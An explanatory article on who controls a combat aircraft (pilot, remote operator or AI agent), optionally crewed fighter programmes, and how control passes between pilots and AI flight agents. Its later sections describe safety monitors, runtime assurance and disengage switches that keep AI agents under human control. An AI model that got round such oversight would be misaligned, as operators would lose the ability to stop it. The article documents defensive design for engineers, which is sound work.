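# Combat aircraft flown by pilots, remote operators or AI, and AI takeover when a pilot is incapacitated

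## Who or what controls a combat aircraft

A modern combat aircraft can be flown by a pilot in the cockpit, a remote operator who sends commands over a radio link, or onboard software. Ordinary fighters need a pilot on board and ordinary military drones have no seat for one, but designers are now working on aircraft that would accept all three kinds of control. Some also propose that the software should take over if the pilot passes out, is badly hurt or dies in flight.

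Control authority is the power to command the aircraft at a given moment. One controller can hold all of it, or several can share it. It is normally shared even in a fighter flown by a healthy pilot, because of how the aircraft converts the pilot's stick movements into turns.

### Fly-by-wire

In the first decades of flight, pilots moved the control surfaces (the hinged panels on the wings and tail that steer an aircraft) by muscle, through cables and pushrods. Hydraulic power later helped them, but the connection from hand to panel stayed mechanical. Fly-by-wire removes that connection. Moving the stick sends an electrical signal to a flight control computer, which combines it with measurements of the aircraft's speed, attitude and rotation. The computer calculates how far each surface should move and drives the actuators that move it. Sensors measure the result, the computer corrects any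 error, and the cycle repeats many times a second.

The first aircraft to depend entirely on such a system was an F-8 Crusader fighter, which the research pilot Gary Krier flew from Edwards Air Force Base in California on 25 May 1972. Engineers had replaced its mechanical controls with wires and a spare computer from the Apollo Moon programme. According to NASA's *F-8 Digital Fly-By-Wire Aircraft* (2002), the F-8 programme lasted 13 years and included 210 flights. Its second phase used three digital computers in parallel so that the aircraft could survive the failure of one.

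*Computers Take Flight* (Tomayko, 2000) describes stick and rudder inputs under the new arrangement as "a small part of a flood of data" that lets the computer stabilise an unstable aeroplane. Designers make the aircraft unstable on purpose, because a stable aircraft tends to settle back into steady flight and so resists turning. An unstable aircraft turns more readily and can have a smaller tail, but it needs constant small corrections, faster than a person can make them. The F-22 fighter and the B-2 bomber are both naturally unstable, so their pilots cannot fly them directly and instead request manoeuvres, which the computer carries out.

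A request of this kind is a signal that can come from the pilot's stick, from a radio receiver relaying the commands of an operator hundreds of kilometres away, or from another program on board. The flight control computer moves the surfaces in the same way for each of them. An aircraft with cables and pushrods would need a machine to pull the cables. The F-8 project was an early step towards this kind of control. NASA and Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment used the aircraft to develop flight control software that ran on the ground, and the pilot could disengage it and return to the controls on board.

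The computer overrides some of the pilot's requests. Rafael Ichaso, a Spanish fighter pilot who wrote the Joint Air Power Competence Centre's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), points out that existing fly-by-wire systems take command when an aircraft exceeds its limit on angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Past a certain angle, the wing stalls. Software therefore already has a small amount of control over aircraft that everyone would call piloted.

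### Layers of control

A person or machine must do at least four jobs on a combat flight. The first is stabilising the aircraft, which takes corrections every fraction of a second. The second is following a path, which includes climbing, holding a heading and landing. The third is tactics, such as deciding whether to attack, from which side, and when to leave. The last is releasing a weapon, which is brief but is the only job whose purpose is to destroy something.

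Engineers can automate any of these layers and leave the others to people, so calling an aircraft "autonomous" means little unless the writer says which layers are automated.

The US Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs), uncrewed jets designed to fly with crewed fighters under their direction, use separate software for two layers of control. "Flight autonomy" takes off, keeps to a planned path and lands. "Mission autonomy" turns a basic direction from a person into complex action, for instance by finding a way round a no-fly zone. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software for CCAs* (2026) describes a February 2026 test in which mission software from the company Collins controlled a YFQ-42A CCA for more than four hours while an operator on the ground gave it commands. The two kinds of software can come from different companies.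 In *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*, the Air Force treats its tests on two different jets as proof that mission software need not be tied to one airframe.

Anduril described the first flight of its YFQ-44A, a rival jet, in October 2025 as semi-autonomous, meaning that no operator was flying it with a stick and throttle, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril's CCA Makes First Flight; YFQ-44A Flies Semi-Autonomously*. In July 2026, the same type fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile. According to Anduril's account, quoted by TWZ (2026), the jet took off, its software received a target track, and an operator then tasked the aircraft. The Air Force said that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons", as reported by D'Urso (2026) in *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time*.

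The headline "Autonomous jet fires missile" would have been defensible but misleading, because the jet was autonomous only in the layers that kept it in the air. A person held the most important layer of control, and the target was digital. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, earlier trials had checked in simulation that the aircraft carried out operator commands precisely. The live shot extended that check to a real missile, but did not test anyone's judgement about a real enemy.

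### Three control modes

A control mode is a setting that determines who or what has control authority over the aircraft. The person in the cockpit has it in piloted mode, someone outside the aircraft has it in remotely operated mode, and the onboard software has it in autonomous mode.

These modes are easy to confuse with whether anyone is aboard. The Royal Air Force plans "manned, unmanned and optionally-manned" operation for its future fighter, Tempest, and calls this combination "scalable autonomy". An optionally manned aircraft can fly with or without a pilot aboard. But a remote operator or onboard software may fly an empty aircraft, and software may also fly an aircraft with a pilot in the seat. Test teams do the latter deliberately, with a safety pilot in the cockpit who can take back control at any time.

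Tempest is one of several projects called "sixth-generation", a label that doesn't specify which control modes an aircraft has. Historians and air forces have never agreed on how to count generations of jet fighter, and one scheme had reached six by 1990. Today the term usually implies better stealth, longer range, long-range missiles and teamwork with uncrewed aircraft, and sometimes the option to fly with no one in the cockpit. China has flown prototypes that many observers put in this class, but Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation*, caution that claims about sixth-generation aircraft remain prospective, since none is yet operational in mature form.

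A remote operator can also work from another aircraft. In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot took control of an uncrewed YFQ-44A in flight, the first time an F-22 had done this, as D'Urso (2026) reported in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*. The Air Force described it as tactical control. A fighter pilot has little attention to spare for steering a second aircraft, so it makes sense for the pilot to assign tasks and for the uncrewed jet to fly itself.

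Because the layers of control are separate, one aircraft can be in different modes for different layers at the same time. The Air Combat Evolution programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, started from the idea that the pilot trusts software to manoeuvre the aircraft but keeps the decisions about strategy, targets and weapons. Such an aircraft is in autonomous mode for flying and in piloted mode for weapons. Writing in 2022 for the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, Ichaso found it hard to picture a pilot running an air battle while software flew the aircraft, and thought it likelier that software would only advise. The case for doubting that software would do the flying has since weakened. By September 2026, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* (2026), AI systems were routinely flying mock dogfights within visual range, and DARPA's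 next step was combat beyond visual range, using sensors and missiles.

### Autopilots and AI agents

Autonomous mode means that software holds control authority. It leaves open what kind of software.

An autopilot follows fixed rules written by an engineer. A simple rule for holding altitude might set the climb rate at one tenth of the height error per second. If the aircraft is 100 metres too low, the autopilot commands a climb of 10 metres per second, and if it is 20 metres too low, 2 metres per second. Anyone who reads the rule can predict what the aircraft will do, but the rule isn't enough to fly a dogfight.

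An AI agent here is software that chooses manoeuvres from sensor data and has usually learned to do so by training. The common method is reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions in a simulator and a scoring rule rewards good outcomes. Over many attempts, the training process adjusts the agent towards actions that earn more reward. Engineers don't write rules such as "break left when the opponent is here", so the agent can cope with situations for which nobody prepared a rule. However, this also means nobody can work out its behaviour by reading a set of rules, and Ichaso warns that poor data or a poor design can teach it ineffective or dangerous choices.

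A single aircraft may use both an AI agent and conventional control laws. The agent can choose a turn while the control laws keep the aircraft stable through it, as they would for a pilot.

### In the loop and on the loop

A person can oversee software in two ways. A human in the loop must approve each action before the software takes it. A human on the loop monitors the software and can intervene, but if they do nothing, the action goes ahead.

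If a pilot loses consciousness, software that needs the pilot's approval to fire (pilot in the loop) cannot use weapons, but software that the pilot only supervises (pilot on the loop) can go on firing with no one able to object. Software that flies the aircraft needs to be able to act without approval, because an aircraft that waits for an unconscious pilot's approval before pulling up will hit the ground. There is therefore good reason to keep a person in the loop for weapons and only on the loop for flying, although Ichaso, in 2022, still treated it as an open question whether software should use weapons while the pilot is unconscious.

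### Load factor

The question of who or what controls a combat aircraft arises partly because fighters can turn harder than people can bear. The load factor, which is lift divided by weight, measures how hard an aircraft is turning and is expressed in g. In straight and level flight, lift equals weight, so the load factor is 1 g.

In a turn the aircraft banks, and its lift tilts with it. Only the vertical part of the lift now holds the aircraft up. To keep its height at a bank angle φ, the aircraft needs lift × cos φ = weight, which gives

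load factor = 1 / cos φ

In a level turn, the g-force rises slowly at first as the bank angle increases, then very steeply. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, gives 2 g at 60 degrees of bank and 5.76 g at 80 degrees. Banking less than four degrees further brings the aircraft to 9 g, at which an 80-kilogram pilot presses into the seat with the weight of 720 kilograms.

High g drives blood towards the lower body, so less returns to the heart and less reaches the brain. Chan and colleagues report that, without protection, many people cannot keep enough blood flowing to the brain above about 4 to 5 g, and lose first their vision and then consciousness.

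Pilots can tolerate more g by tensing the legs and trunk and breathing in short, forced cycles. Even so, the pilot, not the airframe, limits fighters to about 9 g, according to the review *A century of anti-G straining maneuvers*. Software has no such limit, and Ichaso pointed out that when an AI agent is flying, the winning manoeuvre might make the pilot lose consciousness.

### An imagined sortie

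Suppose an optionally crewed fighter takes off with one pilot aboard. This hypothetical flight combines functions that are at very different stages of development.

The fighter takes off in piloted mode. The flight control computer stabilises it, and the pilot holds control authority over everything else. On the way out, the pilot switches on an autopilot to hold the course. The fighter stays in piloted mode because the pilot chose the course and can change it at will.

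Suppose an enemy fighter closes in and the pilot lets an AI agent take over the manoeuvring. This transfer of control authority from one controller to another is called a handover. The aircraft is now in autonomous mode for flying, with the agent holding control authority, but it is still in piloted mode for weapons, and no missile can be fired without the pilot's approval.

Suppose an AI agent is flying a combat aircraft, but the pilot on board must approve any use of weapons. If the agent pulls into an 8 g turn and the pilot loses consciousness, no handover takes place because the agent is already flying. However, the aircraft cannot fire, because the pilot can no longer give approval.

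An operator on the ground sees a warning and takes over. The aircraft is now in remotely operated mode, and the operator has control authority over its path and tactics. The operator orders it to leave the fight and return home. Whether the operator also has authority over the weapons is a separate question that should have been settled before take-off.

Twenty minutes later the radio link fails. The operator can no longer command the aircraft, so control authority passes to the onboard software and the aircraft returns to autonomous mode. This time a simple rule-based routine is enough to follow a stored route to the base and line up with the runway, so the agent that fought the battle isn't needed.

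If the pilot wakes up during an autonomous approach and pulls on the stick, the flight control computer needs a rule for whether to act on that input. The pull would be a command in piloted mode, but in autonomous mode the pilot is only one possible controller and may still be confused.

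## Combat aircraft designed to fly with or without a pilot

No air force operates the fighter in that imagined sortie. The closest aircraft in service is the QF-16, a retired F-16 fighter that Boeing has fitted with remote controls. The US Air Force uses it as a full-size target to test missiles and train the crews who fire them. Boeing leaves the cockpit in place, which makes the QF-16 an optionally crewed aircraft.

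### A fighter turned into a target

On 19 September 2013, a QF-16 took off from Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida with an empty cockpit for the first time. Two Air Force test pilots controlled it from a ground station. Boeing said it climbed to 40,000 feet, flew at 1.47 times the speed of sound, pulled 7 g and landed automatically. Pilots also fly the QF-16 from the cockpit on delivery and training flights.

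The F-16 suits this conversion because it has had fly-by-wire controls since it entered service, so Boeing did not need machinery to move the stick.

The QF-16 shows that the same fighter airframe can fly with or without a pilot, even at supersonic speed and in hard turns. It is much weaker evidence about combat, because remote operators direct it over a military range cleared of other traffic, and it does not have to find an enemy or make decisions. It carries an explosive charge so that the operators can destroy it if it stops responding. The Air Force also expects to lose these aircraft, so it can accept a failure rate that would be intolerable with a person aboard. In later test aircraft based on the F-16, namely the X-62A and those of the VENOM programme, software does more of the flying, but with a safety pilot aboard.

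### What an empty seat requires

Flying without a pilot takes more than an autopilot, because pilots do many small jobs that no one thinks of as flying.

During take-off, for example, the pilot watches the engine and the runway and is ready to stop. Above a certain speed, too little runway remains for braking, so the aircraft has to leave the ground even if something has failed. Software that takes off alone needs the correct value of that speed for the day's weight, wind and runway, and it must detect a failure in time and choose correctly between braking and flying. Landing also requires a precise position. A jet that touches down at 70 metres per second covers 7 metres in a tenth of a second, so position data that old would be 7 metres off.

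The computers also need to survive faults without help. A common arrangement is three computers that calculate the same command and vote, so that two good ones overrule a bad one. Suppose each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a flight. The vote fails only if at least two of them fail, and the chance of that is about

3 × (1/10,000)² = 3 in 100 million

This holds only if the failures are independent. The vote cannot catch a programming error that all three share, and in a crewed aircraft the pilot is the last protection against such an error. Pilots also operate fuel valves, reset equipment and shut down a burning engine, so an optionally crewed aircraft must let software or a remote operator work all of those controls.

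An aircraft flying without a pilot also needs cameras, radar and infrared sensors to find the runway, other aircraft and storm clouds. Designers of new fighters have already done part of this work for other reasons. The Royal Air Force wants a Tempest cockpit with no physical dials or screens, in which a helmet projects the displays in front of the pilot's eyes. The data used to create those displays could also go to onboard software or to an operator on the ground. They would still need other sensors to detect what a pilot notices by looking through the canopy, smelling smoke or feeling an odd vibration.

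Remote operation requires a radio link to carry commands to the aircraft and sensor data back. The link must resist jamming, and an enemy detecting the transmissions is a further risk for a stealth aircraft.

Before an aircraft can be certified to fly with or without a pilot, the developer must show that it is safe for a pilot on board and, separately, that it is safe for people on the ground when there is no pilot to deal with a failure.

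### What a cockpit costs

A cockpit needs an ejection seat, a canopy, oxygen, pressurisation, cooling and displays. Group Captain Andrew Coe, deputy director of the British defence ministry's future combat air programme, said removing it would allow "another tonne's-worth of fuel", according to FlightGlobal. Coe was speaking informally to an aeronautical society, so this is a round number and not a design figure.

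A standard formula from aeronautics shows what a tonne might be worth. If speed, engine efficiency and aerodynamics stay the same, range is proportional to the natural logarithm of take-off weight divided by weight with the tanks empty. Take an invented fighter that weighs 16 tonnes without fuel and carries 8 tonnes of it:

- With a cockpit and pilot, ln(24/16) = 0.405.
- With a tonne of fuel in place of the cockpit, ln(24/15) = 0.470, or 16% more range.
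- With the cockpit still there but a 100-kilogram pilot left at home, ln(23.9/15.9) = 0.408, or about half a per cent more range.

Almost all of the gain comes from removing the cockpit, which an optionally crewed aircraft keeps. Coe then imagined a group of four Tempests, "three uncrewed and one crewed". The three could carry the extra fuel only if they were built without cockpits. That would make them an uncrewed version of a crewed design, rather than aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot.

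The case for higher g runs into the same difficulty. In a level turn,

turn rate = 9.81 × √(n² − 1) / speed

where n is the load factor, speed is in metres per second and the answer is in radians per second. At 250 metres per second, a 9 g turn swings the nose round at about 20 degrees per second, and a 12 g turn at about 27. That would be a large advantage in a dogfight, if the engine could keep the speed up against the added drag. But the wings of a 12 g aircraft must bear a third more load, so they need a stronger and usually heavier structure, and the aircraft would carry that weight on crewed flights as well, when the pilot could not use it. A designer who has to accommodate a pilot therefore has little reason to go far beyond 9 g. The prize is also smaller than it looks, because air-to-air missiles can turn much harder than either aircraft.

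Accommodating a pilot also affects the aircraft's shape, because the canopy has to rise above the fuselage to give the pilot a view. Its seams and curves complicate the smooth outline that a stealth aircraft needs, even on flights without a pilot, since the canopy is still there.

### What each programme has said

The sources for claims that a new fighter will be "optionally manned" vary widely in reliability, so the table separates official statements from company remarks and outside guesses.

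| Aircraft | Position on flying without a pilot | Strength of the source |
|---|---|---|
| Tempest (GCAP) | Optional crewing is an aim; the first aircraft will have pilots | Official |
| B-21 | The design allows for it; the Air Force has chosen a crew of two | Official |
| F-47 | The Air Force presents it as a crewed fighter | Official |
| FCAS fighter | France and Germany have abandoned the aircraft | Official |
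| F-35 | The manufacturer says it could make the jet pilot-optional | Company remark |
| J-36 and J-50 | Observers disagree about what photographs show | Press speculation |

**Tempest.** Britain, Italy and Japan are developing this fighter through the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP). The RAF lists optional crewing as part of the aircraft's "scalable autonomy", but ministers have promised less. In November 2024 the British defence minister Maria Eagle told Parliament that the core aircraft "is being designed to be crewed when it comes into service", with uncrewed options to be explored later (Eagle, 2024, *Global Combat Air Programme*). Three weeks later, in another answer under the same title, Eagle (2024) said that the ministry had made no separate estimates of when crewed and uncrewed versions could arrive, because it was focusing on an aircraft that is "initially" piloted. The ministry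 therefore probably has no firm plan for an uncrewed Tempest. Coe's remark that "some of that stuff" was already going into the design suggests that engineers are leaving room for the option.

British policy on this point has changed. Some years earlier another minister, Jeremy Quin, told the House of Commons that uncrewed aircraft would probably replace the Typhoon, the RAF's current fighter, in air-to-air combat from the mid-2030s, with the core aircraft in a supporting network, as Janes reported. *Unlocking Sixth-Gen Air Power*, from the defence think tank RUSI, now describes GCAP as the part of the British system that delivers the crewed fighter, with uncrewed aircraft in a separate part. *RAF’s Next Fighter Could Be Its Last Crewed Combat Jet* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the head of the RAF, Air Chief Marshal Sir Harv Smyth, wrote that the jet is "perhaps the last crewed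 fighter we will ever build".

On 3 July 2026, the three governments' agency awarded the industrial consortium Edgewing a £4.6 billion contract, which took GCAP into design and development, as Jennings reported in *Edgewing awarded full international GCAP contract*. The RAF gives 2035 as the start of service, while UK Defence Journal's *Britain confirms funding for new sixth gen fighter jet* gives the second half of the 2030s. Britain is also building a demonstrator, a one-off aircraft for testing the technology. Tony Godbold, BAE Systems' delivery director, said at a July 2026 briefing, published by the company as *Team Tempest* (2026), that the demonstrator should be ready by the end of 2027 and start test flights in early 2028. Engineers have already simulated more than 300 hours of flight on the ground, with the aircraft's flight control software driving real actuators. Its crew escape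 system has finished testing, as Learmount notes in *6th-generation fighter takes shape in Lancashire*. Because the demonstrator will carry a crew, its test flights will provide little evidence of whether Tempest can fly without one.

The B-21 bomber, which first flew in 2023, is "designed to accommodate manned or unmanned operations", according to the US Air Force's *B-21 Raider* fact sheet. This is the clearest official American statement about such an aircraft. Air Force Times reports that the service plans to build at least 100 "in variants with and without pilots", but that goes beyond the official wording, which describes a provision in one design and does not promise a separate pilotless variant.

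In July 2026 the Air Force chose a crew of two pilots for the B-21 Raider. The US Air Force's *Air force announces B-21 Raider crew complement* attributes the decision to an analysis of the aircraft's capabilities and mission. The service had earlier considered one pilot and one weapons officer, a recommendation that an official confirmed for TWZ's *Single Pilot B-21 Raider Operations Hint At Advanced AI Capabilities*. That crew would have had no second trained pilot to replace the first. The decision doesn't rule out uncrewed flights later, but it shows that the design's provision for uncrewed flight had not persuaded the Air Force to do without a second pilot.

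**F-47.** When the US Air Force announced Boeing's F-47 in March 2025, it called the aircraft the world's first crewed sixth-generation fighter. That wording distinguishes it from the uncrewed jets due to accompany it and does not imply an uncrewed mode. Descriptions of the F-47 as optionally crewed are guesses based on the sixth-generation label. Stassis (2026) reported in *F-47 program producing test aircraft, on schedule for 2028 flight* that Boeing was producing test aircraft in July 2026, with a first flight due in 2028. In September, Aviation Week's *USAF: Boeing F-47 Design Progressing, First Flight On Track* (2026) reported that the first flight was still on schedule and that the Air Force and Boeing were finalising the design.

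France, Germany and Spain planned a fighter as the centre of their Future Combat Air System (**FCAS**). *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* (Rinke, 2026) reports that the two countries gave up the fighter on 8 June 2026. The manufacturers, Dassault for France and Airbus for Germany and Spain, could not agree on how to build it together. A German official quoted in SpaceWar's *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project* (2026) said that work would continue on the "nervous system" that connects aircraft and drones. Older articles that list FCAS among future optionally crewed fighters are out of date.

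**F-35.** In May 2025 Jim Taiclet, chief executive of Lockheed Martin, told an investment conference that the company "could make the F-35 pilot optional over a relatively modest time frame". He based this on work for the American sixth-generation fighter competition, which Lockheed had just lost to Boeing, according to Breaking Defense's *Lockheed has path to pilot-optional F-35, CEO says*. Taiclet was pitching an upgraded F-35 that would have 80% of a sixth-generation fighter's capability at half the price. TWZ's *What We Just Learned A More Advanced “Ferrari” F-35 Could Include* treats the feasibility of the whole package as doubtful. Taiclet's estimate of two to three years referred to other upgrades, and he gave no more specific time frame for the pilot-optional version.

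Defense One (2025) noted that officials had not publicly discussed a fully autonomous F-35, though one had flown on for 11 minutes in 2023 after its pilot ejected. The flight control computers kept that jet stable, which is only the lowest layer of control. No one had given it a route or a runway, and it crashed.

Lockheed was still making the 80% offer in October 2026, according to Σταύρου's *F-35 με τεχνολογίες 6ης γενιάς* (2026). That month the Pentagon and the company concluded a ten-year framework for buying and modernising F-35s, which still needs authorisation from Congress, according to Seapower Magazine's *Department of War and Lockheed Martin Finalize Landmark 10-Year F-35 Deal* (2026). The Pentagon presents the framework as support for a fifth-generation fleet. It gives Lockheed a longer production run that could include an upgrade, but it is not an order for a pilot-optional jet.

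**J-36 and J-50.** Two large tailless Chinese prototypes, given these names by outside observers, have appeared in photographs and videos since December 2024. Images of the J-36 appear to show two seats side by side, which suggests a crewed aircraft but doesn't rule out an uncrewed mode. Some commentators, judging by the smaller J-50's shape in images, have proposed that it is optionally crewed or uncrewed. An institute in Shenyang has proposed software that would take over from an incapacitated pilot, but the proposal doesn't show whether any prototype has this capability.

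### Whether to keep the cockpit

Building one aircraft for both uses lets an air force postpone choosing between them, a choice nobody can yet make well. A fighter that enters service in 2035 may fly for forty years, and its software will change many times while the airframe stays much the same. Eagle said the British approach is to add autonomous technology to the aircraft as the technology matures. In the meantime, a commander could fly the aircraft without a pilot on the most dangerous missions and put one aboard for flights through civil airspace or for tasks that need judgement on the spot.

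The buyer of an optionally piloted aircraft pays for the equipment to fly both ways, but the aircraft performs little better without a pilot. It still carries the cockpit, so it gains only the small amount of range worked out above. It also remains expensive. Flying a Tempest empty would spare the pilot if it were lost but save little money, so a commander would probably still hesitate to risk it. Early in the programme, Justin Bronk, an analyst at RUSI, warned that the decision whether to develop any piloted or optionally piloted jet would have critical effects on the programme's cost and minimum viable scale, according to Defense News' *Awash in technology hook-ups, Team Tempest longs for steady partners*. Removing the crew completely may not make a large aircraft much cheaper either. The US Air Force considered a drone bomber to accompany the B-21 in 2022 and dropped the idea because it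 would save little money, according to the encyclopaedia article *B 21*, a weaker source than the official ones.

Most of the money is going to separate uncrewed jets that work with piloted aircraft, rather than to aircraft that can fly either way. This lets each aircraft suit its job. The drone has no cockpit and can be cheap enough to lose, while the pilot stays near the fight without having to go first. Brian Moscioni's *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen*, published by the Belfer Center, argues for this approach and recommends that the United States keep crewed aircraft until the end of the century. The F-22 flight of October 2026 gives the idea some practical support. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) describes the pilot's role as that of an airborne "quarterback".

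The division of labour is more convincing than Moscioni's technical reasons for it. One reason is that AI systems hallucinate, or produce confident falsehoods, but this is mainly a problem with language models, and the agents that fly mock dogfights were trained by reinforcement learning instead. Another is human trust, which can change within a few years, let alone by 2100. A deeper objection is that an enemy may jam the link between the fighter and its drones, which must then carry on alone or go home. The better the drones become at carrying on alone, the less they need a pilot nearby, and the pilot's aircraft remains the most valuable target in the formation.

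People who would drop the cockpit point out that an aircraft with no pilot can use the extra tonne for fuel, turn as hard as its structure allows, and fly missions from which nobody expects it to return. Its operators also don't have to spend years training a pilot to fly in it. Companies are already offering such aircraft, including BAE Systems, which unveiled an uncrewed fighter called Brontanax in July 2026, according to *UK's BAE enters uncrewed fighter competition with 'Brontanax'* (Young, 2026). Smyth expects uncrewed fighters to begin flying in British airspace in 2027. The defence ministry has been more cautious and aims to fly a demonstrator of a drone that accompanies crewed fighters "by at least 2030", according to UK Defence Journal's *UK autonomous jet demonstrator to fly by at least 2030*. The two dates may refer to different aircraft.

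The British government's reply, in its Strategic Defence Review as Ryan summarises it, is to keep crewed fighters at the centre of air defence until AI and autonomous systems are capable and reliable enough. Coe made the same point about putting an uncrewed aircraft at the heart of the system: "we cannot guarantee at the moment that environment". This argument is about timing, and each successful test weakens it. Smyth, whose service will fly Tempest, already treats the crewed fighter as having perhaps one generation left.

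An aircraft designed to fly with or without a pilot has the poorest performance figures of the options, but it has an advantage if the pilot passes out. Because it can fly home and land with an empty seat, it already has the automatic landing system, sensors and software-controlled switches needed to bring back an unconscious person. Engineers could fit the same equipment to a purely crewed fighter, but they would have to justify the cost by the rare flights on which a pilot is incapacitated. In either aircraft, the equipment helps only if control passes to the software when the pilot can no longer hand it over.

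## How control passes between a pilot and an AI agent

Since late 2022, American test pilots have handed control to AI agents and taken it back in two kinds of modified F-16. The X-62A VISTA is a one-off, two-seat research aircraft at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The six jets of the VENOM programme, at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, are ordinary fighters with added equipment. In both, the people aboard decide when the agent starts and can stop it at any time.

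### An aircraft built to imitate others

The X-62A, a modified F-16, spent most of its life imitating other aircraft. A pilot moved a second control stick, and a computer, the VISTA Simulation System, made the F-16 respond as the imitated aircraft would. A program can supply the commands in place of the stick. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *X-62 Variable-Stability In-Flight Test Aircraft*, the Air Force gave the aircraft its X-62 designation in 2021, as part of a modernisation that added a module for this purpose, the System for Autonomous Control of the Simulation (SACS). SACS also permits control from the ground, so a pilot, a remote operator or onboard software can fly the same aircraft.

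Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* that the SACS module sends measurements of the aircraft's motion to outside software and turns its replies into instructions for the flight controls. In their September 2024 flights, the outside software was a safety filter supervising a human pilot, and it issued only two commands, a load factor and a roll rate. SACS converted the load factor into a pitch rate, the speed at which the nose should rise. Lower layers of software then calculated how far to move each control surface.

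For an aircraft in level flight with its wings level, the conversion is roughly

pitch rate = 9.81 × (n − 1) / speed

where n is the commanded load factor, speed is in metres per second and the answer is in radians per second. At 250 metres per second, a command for 4 g becomes a pitch rate of 0.118, or about 7 degrees per second. Software connected in this way can demand a hard turn, but it does not position the control surfaces itself.

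### From the pilot to the software

A safety analysis from the Air Force Research Laboratory, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022), describes the handover step by step for a hypothetical test called Have Leash. In the test, a neural network would fly the X-62A, or a similarly equipped Learjet, into formation beside a crewed aircraft.

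Human pilots take off and fly both aircraft to the test range. In the X-62A, the safety pilot sits in front and a test engineer or second test pilot sits behind. The person in the back selects a test point, which is a single planned trial, and the system checks whether the trial can start safely. The X-62A must be far enough from the edge of the range and from the other aircraft for the software to avoid both.

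This check matters because a jet needs room to turn. The radius of a level turn is

radius = speed² / (9.81 × tan φ)

where φ is the bank angle. At 200 metres per second and 60 degrees of bank, the radius is about 2.4 kilometres. An agent that takes over one kilometre from the boundary, heading straight for it, will cross the line in such a turn however good its training. Hobbs and colleagues also assume that the crew will move the boundary only while the safety pilot is flying, so that the limits don't change under the agent.

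If the check succeeds, the person in the back activates the software. The network's pitch, roll, yaw and speed commands first pass through runtime assurance, a simpler program that corrects any command that would cause a collision or take the aircraft out of the range. A component called the control selector then sends the network's commands to the aircraft instead of the pilot's.

### From the software to the pilot

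When the test point is over, the engineer deactivates the software and the safety pilot resumes flying. Hobbs and colleagues also provide three ways for control to return early:

- The safety pilot commands the switch.
- A separate monitor detects that the aircraft has broken a limit, and switches control to the safety pilot.
- The runtime assurance program fails and sends an error signal, which makes the selector switch to the safety pilot.

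The pilot's command reaches the selector through the monitor and bypasses the neural network, so a faulty agent cannot block it. The monitor in this plan is the X-62A's system of "safety trips", which dates from the 1990s. It checks more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current, an aviation news service. It might track variables such as airspeed, load factor, roll rate, angle of attack and the speed at which the control surfaces move. The limits sit inside the F-16's actual flight envelope, which leaves the safety pilot some room to recover.

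A trip disengages the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and gives the safety pilot control. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that the handover can be "disconcerting" because things "still look like they're going bad initially".

A simplified model that Singletary and colleagues use for the aircraft helps to explain the delay. In the model, load factor does not jump to a new commanded value but closes the gap at a rate proportional to its size. Suppose an agent is pulling 6 g when a trip commands 1 g, and suppose the aircraft's time constant is half a second. The load factor after t seconds is then

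n = 1 + 5e^(−t/0.5)

The pilot still feels 2.8 g after half a second and 1.7 g after one second. The aircraft may also still be steeply banked with its nose down, because reducing the load factor doesn't level the wings.

Gray, who flew as a safety pilot in DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, credited the trips with keeping every test "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports that safety pilots never had to use their switch during ACE's 2023 mock dogfights against a piloted F-16. That is good evidence that the agents behaved acceptably inside the envelope, but it doesn't show how well a pilot would have taken over. Automatic trips could also have occurred without a pilot using the switch.

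After ACE ended, Lockheed Martin tested missile-evasion software on the X-62A, again with test pilots aboard who could disengage it (The Aviationist, 2026).

### A switch in an ordinary F-16

The X-62A's protections come from a simulation system that ordinary fighters lack. VENOM fits ordinary F-16s with a kit that connects an AI agent to the flight controls and mission systems. A pilot can hand the jet to the AI or take it back "with the flip of a switch", DARPA (2026) said when it announced the first AI-controlled flights on 16 July.

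DARPA says the kit works without changes to the jet's core software. The agency says it chose this design so that developers could try new agents quickly, without reworking the aircraft. The design probably also improves safety, because when the pilot switches the agent off, the control surfaces still run on software that F-16 pilots already know.

The kit did need one visible mechanical change. An F-16 pilot sets engine power by hand, so engineers added an auto-throttle that lets the agent control thrust. King's *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations* also describes tests in an F-16 flight simulator. They were meant to confirm that no command from the agent, however extreme, could take the aircraft beyond its limits or injure the pilot, though an uncrewed jet would need only the first protection.

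According to the U.S. Air Force's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*, pilots flew the modified jets in June 2026, after months of ground tests, to check that the aircraft worked safely with the new equipment, and agents began to control them in July. On the flight that Svan (2026) described in *Stars and Stripes*, the pilot took off, then stayed ready to take over while the agent flew most of the way.

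In the Air Force's account, the test pilot flies alone and so has to do both jobs that the X-62A's crew can share, running the test and monitoring the aircraft's safety. DARPA describes the role as "human on the loop." DARPA's announcement mentions the switch but no conditions for automatic disengagement, so it is unclear whether VENOM has an equivalent of the X-62A's 200 limits.

*Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (Aviation International News, 2026) reports that Saab has been flying its own AI agents on the Gripen E fighter for about two years. In May 2025, a Gripen E also flew practice engagements beyond visual range with Centaur, an agent from the German company Helsing. The Gripen E keeps its mission software, which handles functions such as sensor control and tactics, separate from flight-critical software. Saab can therefore replace an agent quickly, and a fault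 in the agent should not spread to the software that keeps the jet in the air.

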